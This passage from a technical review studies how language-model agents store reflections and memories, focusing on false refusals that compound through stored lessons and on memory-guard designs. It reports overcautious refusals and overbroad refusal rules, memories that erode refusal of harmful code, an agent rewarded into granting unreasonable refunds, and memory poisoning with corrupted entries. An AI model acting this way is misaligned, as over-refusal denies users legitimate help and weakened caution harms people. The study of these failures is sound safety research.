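The wording of the review prompt matters too. "Explain why this request was harmful" presupposes that it was, and the nurse's chatbot would probably comply by writing about self-harm. Subtler wording can also bias the review. Weng and colleagues created their training examples by telling a model that it was a "safety reviewer" and asking it to identify problems in an earlier answer. The prompt allowed that the answer might be safe, but then asked for improvements. In one example from the trained model, the initial answer had already declined to give harmful instructions, but the reflection called for more emphasis on the dangers, and the revised answer was a longer warning.

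A developer can make the prompt more neutral by asking the model what in the conversation shows harmful intent, what harmless reasons someone might have for asking, and whether a safe answer exists. To check for bias, the developer can have each refusal reviewed twice, once with a prompt written as if the refusal was right and once with a prompt written as if it was wrong. If the verdict changes with the prompt, it is weak evidence about the refusal, and the system shouldn't store a lesson based on it.

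## Storing reflections and reading them again

A mistake in a stored reflection can do harm for as long as the reflection stays in the store, because the model may read it with every later request that seems to match. If the system instead discards the reflection after one reply, the mistake can spoil only that reply. Most of the evidence on stored reflections comes from agents that retry tasks they have failed, and very little of it concerns refusals.

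### How Reflexion works

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described a design that researchers still use. An *actor* attempts the task, an *evaluator* scores the attempt, and a *self-reflection model* explains what went wrong. One language model can fill all three roles, and its weights never change.

1. The actor attempts the task, which produces a record τ of its actions and what it observed.
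2. The evaluator turns the record into a score, often just pass or fail.
3. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model reads the record, the score and the existing memory, and writes a short account of the mistake and a new plan.
4. The system adds this reflection to the memory. The memory usually holds one to three reflections, to keep the context short.
5. The task starts again from the beginning, with the reflections in the actor's context.

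The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the agent runs out of tries.

In one example from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took a mug from desk 1 but overlooked the lamp on that desk, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp there, which failed because desk 2 had none. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. The next attempt succeeded. The advice about the order was doubtful, since looking for the mug first had done no harm, but the lamp's location was correct and useful.

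The agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts when it used reflections, but without them it stopped improving after six or seven rounds. Shinn and colleagues also compared reflections with raw records on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. Adding a written reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the model only its latest attempt. This supports the idea that a reflection can preserve the diagnosis better than a raw record.

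Reflexion did not help on WebShop, a task where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The researchers stopped the test after four rounds without improvement. They found the agent's reflections unhelpful and acknowledged that the method can get stuck on a poor strategy. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses Reflexion's design, with a memory of at most three reflections.

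### How much depends on the evaluator

A programming experiment separated the effect of reflection from the effect of the evaluator. GPT-4 wrote solutions to 50 hard Rust problems, and the evaluator was a set of tests that GPT-4 had also written. It solved 60% of the problems with neither reflection nor tests, 68% with both, 60% with tests alone, and 52% with reflection alone. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the earlier finding that models often spoil correct answers when they have no external feedback on which answers are wrong.

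A poor evaluator can also end the loop too early. On MBPP, a set of Python problems, 16.3% of the solutions that passed GPT-4's tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. On HumanEval, another Python set, only 1.4% of the passing solutions were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. Shinn and colleagues considered passing a wrong solution worse than failing a correct one, because the agent submits a passing solution without checking it again.

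In a refusal loop, a false refusal that a reviewer approves is the equivalent of a wrongly passed solution. The nurse's chatbot approved its own refusal, so nothing prompted it to reconsider. It then stored a lesson based on the mistaken refusal, which Reflexion would not have done.

### When an agent keeps a wrong reflection

*Honest Lying* examines Reflexion agents whose stored reflections are wrong. It uses the term *memory confabulation* for cases where an agent writes a false account of its task into memory and keeps acting on it, even though every new attempt begins with the correct task description.

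They needed a definition that a program could check, so they count a reflection as confabulated if it doesn't name the task's target object, such as a mug. This crude definition would include "Search every drawer before leaving the room", which isn't false, and exclude a reflection that named the mug but misdiagnosed the failure.

They also measured how often an agent repeats itself, with the *Reflection Repetition Rate*:

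RRR = |{r_i : i ≥ 1 and sim(r_i, r_j) ≥ 0.85 for some j < i}| / (|M| − 1)

Here M is the set of reflections r₀, r₁, r₂, … that the agent wrote for one task, and sim measures how closely two texts match, from 0 to 1. The formula gives the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four are near copies, the RRR is 0.75. The researchers call a task's memory *frozen* if its RRR is at least 0.5.

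They applied both measures to published logs of Reflexion running on gpt-3.5-turbo, an old model, with up to 15 attempts at each of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. Fifty tasks needed at least one reflection, and 16 of those (32%) had frozen memories. None of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the correct object. In one case, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

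Other experiments make it more plausible that an agent could ignore a task description it can see. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), agents that had formed a wrong belief about their surroundings mostly kept it after seeing evidence against it. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. Given a new arithmetic problem, it recognised that the answer was 61 but still doubled it to 122. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration.

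The figures in *Honest Lying* also raise doubts. Tasks with frozen memories took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the others, and the rank correlation between RRR and the number of attempts was 0.81. Part of that correlation is automatic, because an agent that succeeds after one reflection has no chance to repeat itself. The complete absence of the right object is also suspicious, because the researchers took each object's name from a game file's directory and not from the task text in the log. A mismatch between files and logs would produce the same result, and the researchers don't report checking for a mismatch.

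### Did the memory cause the failures?

An agent might repeat itself because its memory misleads it, or because the task is too hard and it can't think of anything better to write. To separate these explanations, the researchers reran the 16 tasks with up to ten attempts each, erasing the memory before every attempt. The agent immediately solved two tasks that had each taken it seven or eight attempts with memory, so the reflections had probably held it back. It failed the other 14 even without memory, which the researchers attribute to a lack of ability.

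This limits the claim considerably, and an inconsistency in the paper limits it further. The paper counts none of the 16 tasks as solved in the original runs, but it also lists a number of "trials-to-solve" for each task, ranging from 2 to 14. If the list is right, the agent solved ten of the 14 "too hard" tasks within ten attempts while its memory was full of reflections about the wrong object. Erasing the memory would then have made the agent worse on most of the 16 tasks.

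*Is this machine playing?* (2026) offers cleaner evidence that a single false belief can harm an agent's performance. An agent in a building game had written in its memory that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased only that belief, the agent built significantly taller towers, an improvement that is hard to attribute to anything else.

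### Replacing self-diagnosis with facts from the record

*Honest Lying* tested two repairs on the 16 tasks. The first required the agent to quote the step that failed, give its cause and write a new plan. It solved two tasks, no more than erasing the memory did. The second gave part of the diagnosis to a program, which searched the record for commands that got the reply "Nothing happens" and commands that the agent had repeated, then listed these failures in the reflection prompt.

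When the prompt listed the failures, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the correct object, the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved three tasks. The extra task also involved a mug and a desk lamp. The listed failure led the agent to search for a different lamp, and it succeeded after four attempts. But the new prompt also restated the task and told the agent to name exact objects, which could account for much of the 86%.

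A somewhat stronger model, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without any repair, but it still solved only two of the 16 tasks. Its reflections were numbered plans, and on one task it failed in a new way by typing lines of the plan as commands for nine attempts in a row. No one appears to have repeated the test on a current frontier model, so newer models may no longer name the wrong object. Repetition seems more persistent, since gpt-4o-mini's RRR was still 0.53.

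The researchers blame frozen memories on feedback that reports only success or failure. On WebShop, which gives such feedback, 55 of the 67 tasks they examined (82%) had frozen memories. On HumanEval, where a failed test identifies the input that went wrong, 4 of 23 did (17%). The two sets differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. On the four frozen HumanEval problems, adding the details of the failed test fixed one problem and broke another.

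A refusal log usually contains even less feedback than WebShop, because nobody marks the refusal as a failure. A program could still extract some facts from it, such as the user's exact words, whether the user explained the request afterwards, and whether the model answered a similar request elsewhere. A reflection based on these facts would be harder to get wrong than one that answers "Why did you refuse?"

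### Why a refusal rule meets no counter-evidence

Du's example shows how a false belief can persist, because an agent that stops using a tool never learns that the tool works. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes the same process formally. A memory that records only "API X failed" leaves out alternative explanations, such as a brief outage, so the agent has no reason to test them and collects only evidence that fits what it already believes.

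The same reasoning should apply to refusals, although no published experiment appears to have tested it. Suppose the chatbot stores the rule "refuse dose questions". When the pharmacist asks one, the chatbot refuses and never sees that an answer would have been harmless. In the terms of probability theory, let H be the claim that dose questions are dangerous. An observation changes the odds of H according to

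new odds = old odds × P(observation | H) / P(observation | not H)

After a refusal, the chatbot observes only that it refused. A chatbot that follows the rule would refuse whether or not H is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the refusal should not change the odds of H. A careless system would count the refusal as another dangerous request. If it treated each refusal as twice as likely under H, three refusals would multiply the odds by eight without any new evidence about danger.

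The ALFWorld agent had a better chance of discovering its mistake than a chatbot that refuses the pharmacist. The agent saw the correct task before every attempt and a failing score after each one, while the chatbot gets no score.

This argument has limits. If the rule raised the chance of refusing a dose question from 3% to 8%, the chatbot would still answer 92% of them, although a log that keeps only refusals would omit those answers. Even a recorded answer doesn't show that answering was harmless, because the conversation seldom reveals what the user did with it. Evidence against the rule can also sometimes appear after a refusal, as when the pharmacist replies that she is checking a prescription. The danger is therefore greatest when the model almost always follows the rule and the system ignores what users write after a refusal.

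*Belief Memory* proposes storing several explanations with a probability for each, so that the agent can still see the alternatives when it acts. Du suggests confidence scores, checks for contradictions between memories, and expiry dates. An expiry date gives the model a chance to answer dose questions again. An agent can retry a failed tool with little risk, but a chatbot that answered a dangerous question to see what happened could hurt someone. Sending a random sample of refusals to a human reviewer would produce evidence against mistaken refusals without that risk.

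### When one false refusal leads to more

Du warns that a wrong reflection does more damage the longer an agent runs, because it can influence thousands of later decisions. A simple calculation shows when the damage multiplies. Define three quantities:

- s is the share of false refusals that the system stores as lessons.
- m is the number of later acceptable requests that each lesson matches.
- q is how much a matching lesson raises the probability of refusal.

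Their product, R = s × m × q, is the average number of new false refusals that each false refusal causes. It works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. If R is below 1, each round of errors is smaller than the last, and the total is the original number multiplied by

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the system stores 60% of false refusals, each stored lesson matches 20 acceptable requests, and each match raises the chance of refusal by 5 percentage points. Then R = 0.6 × 20 × 0.05 = 0.6, and the total number of false refusals is 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original number. If each lesson matches 40 requests instead, R = 1.2 and each round produces more false refusals than the last. The table starts from 100 false refusals.

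| Round | New false refusals, R = 0.6 | Running total | New false refusals, R = 1.2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original errors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 160 | 120 | 220 |
| 2 | 36 | 196 | 144 | 364 |
| 3 | 22 | 218 | 173 | 537 |
| 4 | 13 | 231 | 207 | 744 |
| Eventually | 0 | 250 | Growth until saturation | |

The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors, that s, m and q stay constant, and that the effects of several lessons add up. The last assumption must eventually fail, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the number of dose questions is limited. The errors then level off, possibly with the chatbot refusing nearly every dose question.

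The tenth copy of a lesson such as "refuse dose questions" probably adds little to the first. If the system merged duplicates perfectly, the original lessons would still cause false refusals, but those refusals would add no new lessons. The total would then be 1 + R times the original, or 1.6 times with 20 matches and 2.2 times with 40. Removing near copies, which the RRR is designed to detect, could stop the growth but would leave the original mistake in place.

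With s and q as above, errors multiply without limit once a lesson matches more than about 33 requests, since 1 / (0.6 × 0.05) = 33.3. A busy chatbot could pass that number in a day. An expiry date lowers m. A reviewer who catches half of the false refusals before storage halves s, which would lower R from 1.2 to 0.6 for a lesson with 40 matches.

The value of q is the hardest to estimate. The assumed 5 points is close to the 5.4-point rise in Llama-3.1-8B's false refusals after three example refusals in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, but written lessons may have a much stronger effect. *The Memory Trap* tested notes that models wrote after users complained that lenient feedback had let errors through. In new sessions, the models judged 40 sound arguments. They claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of them without the notes, but four of the five models did so in 46% to 65% with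 the notes. If a refusal lesson had a similar effect, q would be around 0.4 and R would be 4.8 even with only 20 matches, though judging arguments isn't the same as refusing requests.

The same research suggests that m may be large too, because models tend to write lessons that are too broad. Of 599 notes about permission to skip confirmation, 93% covered more than the user's instruction had. The research illustrates the danger with two versions of a note. The first, (act, c₀), is an instruction to act directly in situation c₀. The second, (act, ·), has lost the condition and applies everywhere. If acting directly is harmful outside c₀, an agent that follows the first note exactly never causes harm, but one that follows the second causes harm in every situation except c₀.

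A correct refusal can produce a false lesson in the same way. The chatbot is right to withhold a dose from someone who says they want to die. But if only one dose question in a hundred comes with such a statement, a note that omits this condition is wrong for the other 99. R counts only lessons from false refusals, so it leaves out this source of error. The next section covers *Membrane*, LiSA and memories linked to their evidence, which are attempts to keep such conditions attached to the lessons.

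### Memory that weakens caution

Stored experience can also make a model refuse too little. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with the strategies in its context. It refused 54.4% of them, down from 99.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter or so of cases, the agent apparently neither refused nor produced working harmful code.

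None of the software problems was about refusing, so the strategies could have this effect without containing a bad rule about safety. The researchers suspect that agents rely on past experience without reflecting on it critically. Telling the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide for itself lowered attack success to 13.1% and raised refusals to 66.9%, which recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

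Another experiment simulated a customer service agent over 100 conversations. The agent's behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable for a long time, then became much less safe by the 60th conversation. Between the 50th and 60th, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. This is one simulation with few test requests, but it shows how an agent could turn a mistake into a policy after being rewarded for it once.

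In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) study biased ratings. They gave nine models memories that mixed sound advice with misleading advice on subjects such as health and finance, then asked three rounds of related questions. After each round, the system added the model's response to the memory. In one condition, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the initial memories, rather than the models under test, and people reviewed them, so the test measures how models use bad memories more than how they create them.

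The paper reports that, with biased feedback, the average share of misled responses rose across rounds from 71.6% to 84.9% and then 87.8%. The first figure looks too low, since the results for individual models average about 75%. Later rounds also seem to have been harder, because models without any memory tended to do worse in them too. Comparing conditions within the same round avoids both problems. In the final round, about 88% of responses were misled with biased feedback and 80% without it. Biased feedback therefore made the models less safe, but by less than the rise across rounds suggests.

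The memory often had a larger effect than the feedback. On the question-answering tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was misled in 21% of final-round responses with no memory, 55% with the mixed memory, and 80% when biased feedback was added. But on tasks that involved tools, removing the memory made little difference to the two models tested.

Safety can also decline when nobody plants bad advice or rewards shortcuts. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied office assistants that built up memories of harmless emails and requests. In one early test, an assistant handling emails from the energy company Enron committed more violations over time. Violations also rose for an assistant without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. A rise in violations over time therefore doesn't show on its own that memory is the cause.

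To remove this effect, the researchers froze copies of the memory at different sizes and gave each copy the same 40 test requests. They attributed a violation to the memory only if the assistant behaved safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. In two simulated offices, the rate of these violations rose to roughly 30% to 50% for memory systems that searched broadly through old records. It mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a system limited to recent items. These rates exaggerate the everyday risk because the researchers chose requests that had already caused violations in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The rates also don't show the memory's net effect, because they exclude cases where it prevented a violation.

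Most of these violations were leaks or unsupported claims, not failures to refuse. In one example, the assistant had combined two employees' severance terms into a stored summary that gave a range of £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which appeared in neither employee's terms. Merging several refusals into one reflection could similarly produce a rule that none of the original cases supports.

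The method transfers well to refusals. A developer could freeze the memory after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 requests, test each copy on the same harmful and acceptable prompts, and compare the results with those of a model without memory. The test needs both kinds of prompt because the same memory can lead a model to refuse acceptable requests and comply with harmful ones. For example, a chatbot might refuse more dose questions because of the nurse's case, while complying with more requests for harmful code because of its successes on ordinary programming tasks.

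## Memories that record when not to refuse

A note such as "refuse dose questions" applies to a person who wants to die, but also to a nurse, a parent or a pharmacist. A memory can reduce these mistaken refusals by storing exceptions with each rule, holding a rule back until enough cases have confirmed it, or keeping the original conversation available for checking. Researchers tested all three kinds of design in 2026, and each still needs some outside signal about which refusals were right.

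### Entries with a reason to block and a reason to allow

*Membrane* describes a guard that reads each request before the main model does and consults a memory of up to 200 entries. One half of an entry lists conditions that together justify blocking a request. The other half describes similar requests that the guard must let through. For the dose example, an entry might read:

- **Block** if the user has expressed a wish to die and asks how much of a medicine it would take.
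- **Allow** if the user asks for the standard maximum, or for a child's dose, and has expressed no such wish.

The system learns from pairs, each made up of a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it.

1. The guard judges both requests. It may wrongly let the harmful one through or wrongly block the harmless one.
2. A planner, which is a language model, compares the result with the entries already in memory. It creates an entry if none covers the pattern, updates one that needs sharpening, deletes one that misled the guard, or changes nothing.
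3. A writer, also a language model, takes the blocking conditions from the harmful request and the allowing conditions from the harmless one.
4. An ordinary program rejects entries that lack required fields or nearly duplicate an existing entry.

When a new request arrives, software finds the 15 most similar entries. A critic (another call to a language model) drops those that don't apply, and the guard decides with the remaining entries in its context. Without the critic, a question about the right dose of plant fertiliser might bring up the paracetamol entry just because both mention doses.

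### The harmless example does the work

The researchers tested the guard on the harmful requests in HarmBench and the harmful agent tasks in AgentHarm, each with a harmless counterpart. Learning without pairs raised the FRR from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm. It also raised the share of harmful requests the guard let through, from 9.1% to 12.3% on HarmBench and from 25.9% to 28.3% on AgentHarm.

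A further experiment built up the system one part at a time. Each row from the fourth onwards adds something to the row above it.

| What the guard had | HarmBench FRR | HarmBench ASR | AgentHarm FRR | AgentHarm ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 4.3% | 52.8% | 14.3% | 36.2% |
| Past requests with the guard's verdicts | 1.9% | 42.4% | 12.7% | 30.3% |
| Entries with blocking conditions only | 13.7% | 15.5% | 27.3% | 18.7% |
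| A field for allowing conditions | 12.2% | 13.7% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| A harmless counterpart to learn from | 3.7% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| The critic | 3.9% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 21.7% |

Entries that only described what to block stopped many more harmful requests, but they tripled the FRR on HarmBench and nearly doubled it on AgentHarm. These entries resemble the lesson the nurse's chatbot stored.

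Giving each entry a field for exceptions hardly helped. According to the researchers, the writer had little to put in the field until it saw a harmless counterpart. A reflection prompt that asks a model to describe similar requests that deserve an answer may therefore achieve little unless it also includes a real request of that kind.

With all its parts in place, the guard refused about as many harmless requests as it had with no memory, while letting far fewer harmful ones through. On these tests, the pairs removed a side effect of the memory but did not make the guard more willing to help than it had been without one. But the harmless counterparts for HarmBench were easy to recognise as harmless. Three of the researchers rated a sample for how harmful they looked, from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.23.

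XSTest and the hard subset of OR-Bench are closer to the nurse's question, because their harmless prompts sound alarming and other people wrote them. On XSTest, the guard's FRR was 16.0% without the memory and 9.1% with it. On the OR-Bench subset, the memory cut the rate from 56.9% to 33.5%. The guard blocked almost the same share of XSTest's harmful prompts as before (89.7%, compared with 89.5%). This is the best evidence so far that a memory can reduce false refusals, although the guard still refused a third of the OR-Bench prompts.

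### How far the gains extend

Two earlier guards with memories, GuardAgent and AGrail, refused between 28% and 53% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks, depending on the guard and the test condition. *Membrane* reports that its own guard refused 7% to 14%. On average, that guard let through 28% of harmful tasks, compared with 40% for AGrail and 19% for GuardAgent, though GuardAgent also refused over half of the harmless tasks.

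The figure of 7% to 14% holds only for Qwen3-8B, the model in the main experiments. The system refused 35% to 48% of the harmless tasks with Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, and 11% to 42% with three other models. These rates overlap with those of the earlier guards, so a developer can't assume that storing exceptions will keep false refusals low on a different model.

False refusals also increased when the memory kept learning during use. In 12 simulated streams of requests, the guard started with a small memory and faced a type of attack the memory didn't cover. By the end, the ASR had fallen in all 12 streams, but the FRR had risen in 11. In the stream with the largest FRR increase, the rate on agent tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%, while the ASR dropped from 73.9% to 34.5%. The researchers note that the final rates were close to those of a guard with a full starting memory.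 That suggests the FRR may level off, but each stream ended after 176 or 320 pairs, which is too early to be sure.

Even in these streams, every harmful request came with a harmless counterpart. AgentHarm includes these counterparts, and the researchers had a large model write them for HarmBench. A chatbot in ordinary use gets requests without counterparts, so somebody would have to find or write them. The chatbot's own log may contain suitable ones, since models sometimes refuse a request and answer a nearly identical one.

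In the dose example, paired learning would catch an overly broad lesson drawn from a correct refusal. If a clinician confirms that the chatbot was right to withhold the number from the person who wanted to die, and the system pairs that case with the nurse's question, marked harmless, then the entry includes the exception and the pharmacist gets an answer.

Paired learning would not catch the original mistake. If the chatbot has already classified the nurse's question as harmful, the writer will take the blocking conditions from her question. The allowing half would then cover only milder questions, such as what paracetamol is for.

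### When entries are wrong

The researchers simulated this kind of error as sabotage, adding entries that marked harmless requests as harmful, but an honest mistake would produce similar entries. When 20% of the examples were corrupted and went through the normal learning process, the FRR rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. It rose to 32.1% when the attacker wrote entries directly into the memory with the same authority as existing entries.

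Corruption in the other direction, marking harmful requests as safe, never raised the ASR above 2.5%, compared with 2.1% for a clean memory. The researchers explain this by saying that the guard treats entries as advice rather than orders. But that should also have protected harmless requests from wrongful refusal. Entries that favored refusing seem to have influenced the guard more than entries that favored complying, which is a problem for a system that learns from its own refusals.

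To fix this, they weight each entry by its source. The software ranks entries by similarity multiplied by weight, and entries that nobody has vetted get a weight of 0.1 instead of 1. Similarity can't exceed 1, so an unvetted entry scores at most 0.1 and ranks below almost any vetted one. In practice, the low weight kept all the corrupted entries from reaching the guard, and the FRR returned to 10.8%.

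A refusal loop would not get this protection automatically. The system gives full weight to entries it writes through its normal learning process, and the mistaken lesson about the nurse would be one of them. A developer could reserve full weight for lessons that a human or another outside signal has confirmed. But if no lessons have been confirmed, the weights have no effect, because multiplying every score by 0.1 leaves the ranking unchanged.

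### Waiting for confirmation

Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, designed a memory for cases where the verdicts are doubtful. It learns only from reports of the guard's mistakes, each consisting of a request and the decision the guard should have made. A refusal that nobody contests adds nothing to the memory. This restriction alone would have kept the nurse's chatbot from storing its lesson, which rested on the chatbot's own approval. However, the chatbot would not learn of its mistake if the nurse left without complaining.

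At the end of each day, a larger model turns the new reports into *broad rules* that each recommend allowing or refusing something. For example, one rule was that sharing public information is appropriate even for professionals in confidential roles. When similar cases have opposite verdicts, a program also writes *local rules* that list the details that differ between the cases.

The guard doesn't see a broad rule until enough cases have confirmed it. Let θ be the probability that the rule is right the next time it applies, s the number of cases that confirmed it, and c the number that contradicted it. If every value of θ is equally plausible at the start, the evidence gives

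θ ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

This *Beta distribution* describes how plausible each value of θ is after those cases. The system shows the rule to the guard if the distribution's 5% quantile, the value that θ exceeds with 95% probability, is at least 0.55.

For a rule that no case has contradicted, the calculation is short. The probability that θ lies below some value x is then x to the power s + 1. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for x gives

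5% quantile = 0.05^(1 / (s + 1))

With one confirmation, that is the square root of 0.05, or 0.22. With ten, it is the eleventh root, or 0.76.

| Confirmations | Contradictions | Share of cases the rule got right | 5% quantile | Does the guard see the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 0.47 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
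| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 0.48 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |

The first five rules in the table all have perfect records, so a system that scored rules only by their share of correct cases would rate them equally. A single contradiction hides a rule that has only five confirmations, and the rule needs two more confirmations to reappear.

Developers can set separate thresholds for rules that recommend refusing and rules that recommend allowing. Raising the refusal threshold to 0.7, for instance, would require eight confirmations without a contradiction. Kim and colleagues did not show that separate thresholds control the balance between the two kinds of error.

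Local rules don't have to pass the test. Kim and colleagues argue that requiring it would suppress the warnings the guard most needs near a boundary. The guard receives each local rule with counts of its confirmations and contradictions.

### What happens when a fifth of the reports are wrong

Kim and colleagues simulated ten days of use on two privacy benchmarks and five days on AgentHarm, with 50 or 60 requests a day. They scored the guard with macro-F1, which averages the guard's performance on allowing and refusing, so a guard that refuses everything scores badly. They then reversed the verdict in some randomly chosen reports.

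These reversed reports closely resemble the nurse's case. Every report is about a mistake, and the guard has only two possible decisions, so reversing the verdict marks the mistake as correct. In the nurse's case, the memory would record that refusing was right.

| Memory | Macro-F1, all reports correct | Macro-F1, 20% of reports reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.863 |
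| Broad rules, always shown (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| Broad and local rules, with the Beta test | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Broad rules worked well when the reports were correct, but their scores fell the most when some were wrong, since a rule based on a false report can cause many later errors. The Beta test made little difference when all the reports were correct (0.959 without it). With 20% of the reports reversed, removing the test lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854. Replacing it with a test of the share of cases each rule got right gave 0.883, so a little over half of the benefit came from taking the amount of evidence into account.

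The simulation was easier than real use would be. Every mistake led to a report, whereas many users say nothing after a refusal. The errors in the reports were also random, while real complaints mostly push towards answering more. And 20% is a low error rate for a refusal loop. If a chatbot judges all its own refusals correct, every false refusal in its log has the wrong verdict, and false refusals made up 61% of the log in the earlier illustration. Macro-F1 also combines both kinds of error, so we can't tell from the results how many harmless requests the guard refused.

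The system can also overcount the confirmations for a new rule. It groups each day's reports into one batch and starts a new rule with one confirmation for every report in the batch that has the same verdict, whatever its subject. Suppose that in one day users report eight requests the guard should have refused, one about doses and seven about private data. A new rule against dose questions would start with eight confirmations and a quantile of 0.72, although only one case supports it. A developer who adopts the method should count only the cases to which the rule applies.

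The Beta test would delay the mistaken lesson in the nurse's chatbot but not stop it. If the chatbot counted its own refusals as confirmations, refusing the nurse, the parent and the pharmacist would bring the quantile to 0.47, and two more refusals would take it past the threshold. The formula treats confirmations as independent, but these refusals all stem from the same misreading. The test would work better if the pharmacist complained, because her contradiction would raise the number of confirmations required from five to seven.

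Local rules could distinguish the nurse from the person who wants to die only if the memory held both cases. Only mistakes produce reports, so a correct refusal would not be recorded. The memory might contain only complaints from people like the nurse. After five of them, a broad rule to answer dose questions would pass the test even without an exception for people who want to die. The guard might still refuse someone who said they wanted to die, but it would do so without guidance from the memory.

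One wrong verdict could also create a misleading local rule, since two similar cases with opposite verdicts are enough to produce one. If refusing the nurse were marked as correct and refusing the pharmacist as a mistake, the program might base the rule on the user's profession.

### A block is not a verdict on the task

When a guard blocks something, the log records what the guard did, not whether the task was unsafe, and the two can differ widely. In about 60% of the tasks in Cheng and colleagues' stream, the user wants something legitimate but an attacker has planted a tool that tries to divert the agent. With a guard but no safety notes, the agent completed 0.17% of these tasks and 31% ended in an unsafe outcome, so most ended safely but unfinished.

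When the system revised its notes after every task, the agent completed 79% of the same tasks, and unsafe outcomes fell to 10%. The agent could therefore have done most of the unfinished work safely. A system that treated each block as permanent proof of danger would have learned to avoid that work.

Cheng and colleagues also penalised overblocking when they trained their guard. The guard gained 0.5 points for recognising a safe event, lost 0.5 for flagging one as unsafe, and lost more for letting an unsafe event through. In the dose example, this scoring would discourage the chatbot from refusing the nurse only if the feedback identified her question as safe. If the only feedback were the chatbot's own approval, the system would reward the refusal.

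But on 100 new tasks from the other benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, the revised notes did worse than the originals. Unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23%, and completed tasks fell from 73% to 67%. A difference of six tasks could be chance, but both measures got worse. The system also removes exact examples from its notes so that they apply more widely, which makes it harder for the agent to tell whether a note fits its current task.

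### Keeping the original record within reach

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps every lesson connected to the run that produced it. Its memory has three layers. The top layer holds short lessons, each stating what to do, when it applies, and whether the original attempt succeeded. Each lesson links to a summary of why that attempt succeeded or failed, and to the attempt's full record. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open the linked files when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt, and again whenever an action fails.

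Lee and colleagues tested this on household, science, crafting and tool-use tasks, none of which concerned refusals. The agent scored 90.2 on average with linked lessons, 87.0 with the same lessons unlinked, and 79.5 with no memory. They also measured how often the agent failed tasks it usually solved without memory. This *regression* rate was 4.5% with links and 6.5% without.

Some regression happens by chance. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. To find the failures that memory caused, they had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 355 cases, from five memory systems, in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved three times without it. The judge traced 184 (52%) to a lesson the agent had followed. In 70 cases the lesson was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but didn't apply to the task. The chatbot's rule about doses could cause either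 kind of failure. Wrong or inapplicable lessons accounted for 26 failures when lessons were unlinked and 13 when they were linked.

These counts are small, and the links may not explain the whole difference. Only the agent with linked lessons was told to check doubtful ones, and that instruction could have made it more careful in general. In the household, science and crafting tasks, it did better than the agent with unlinked lessons even in runs where it never opened a source file.

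With a link to the nurse's conversation, the chatbot could check its lesson before refusing the pharmacist. It could see that the nurse had asked for a standard limit and never mentioned self-harm, which contradicts the lesson, and that the lesson rested on a single conversation. If the log recorded which lesson was in the context at each refusal, a developer could exclude refusals that the lesson had influenced, which would make the Beta test much less likely to give a misleading result.

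But the instructions that Lee and colleagues used would probably not lead the model to open the source conversation. The chatbot recorded its refusal to answer the nurse as a success, no other lesson conflicts with the one it stored, and "questions about maximum doses signal self-harm" is detailed enough to act on. Refusing doesn't produce an error message either. A refusal system would need an extra instruction to open the source before refusing because of a stored lesson. Even then, the model has already misread the conversation once and might see the same danger in it again.

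## Training on self-generated reflections

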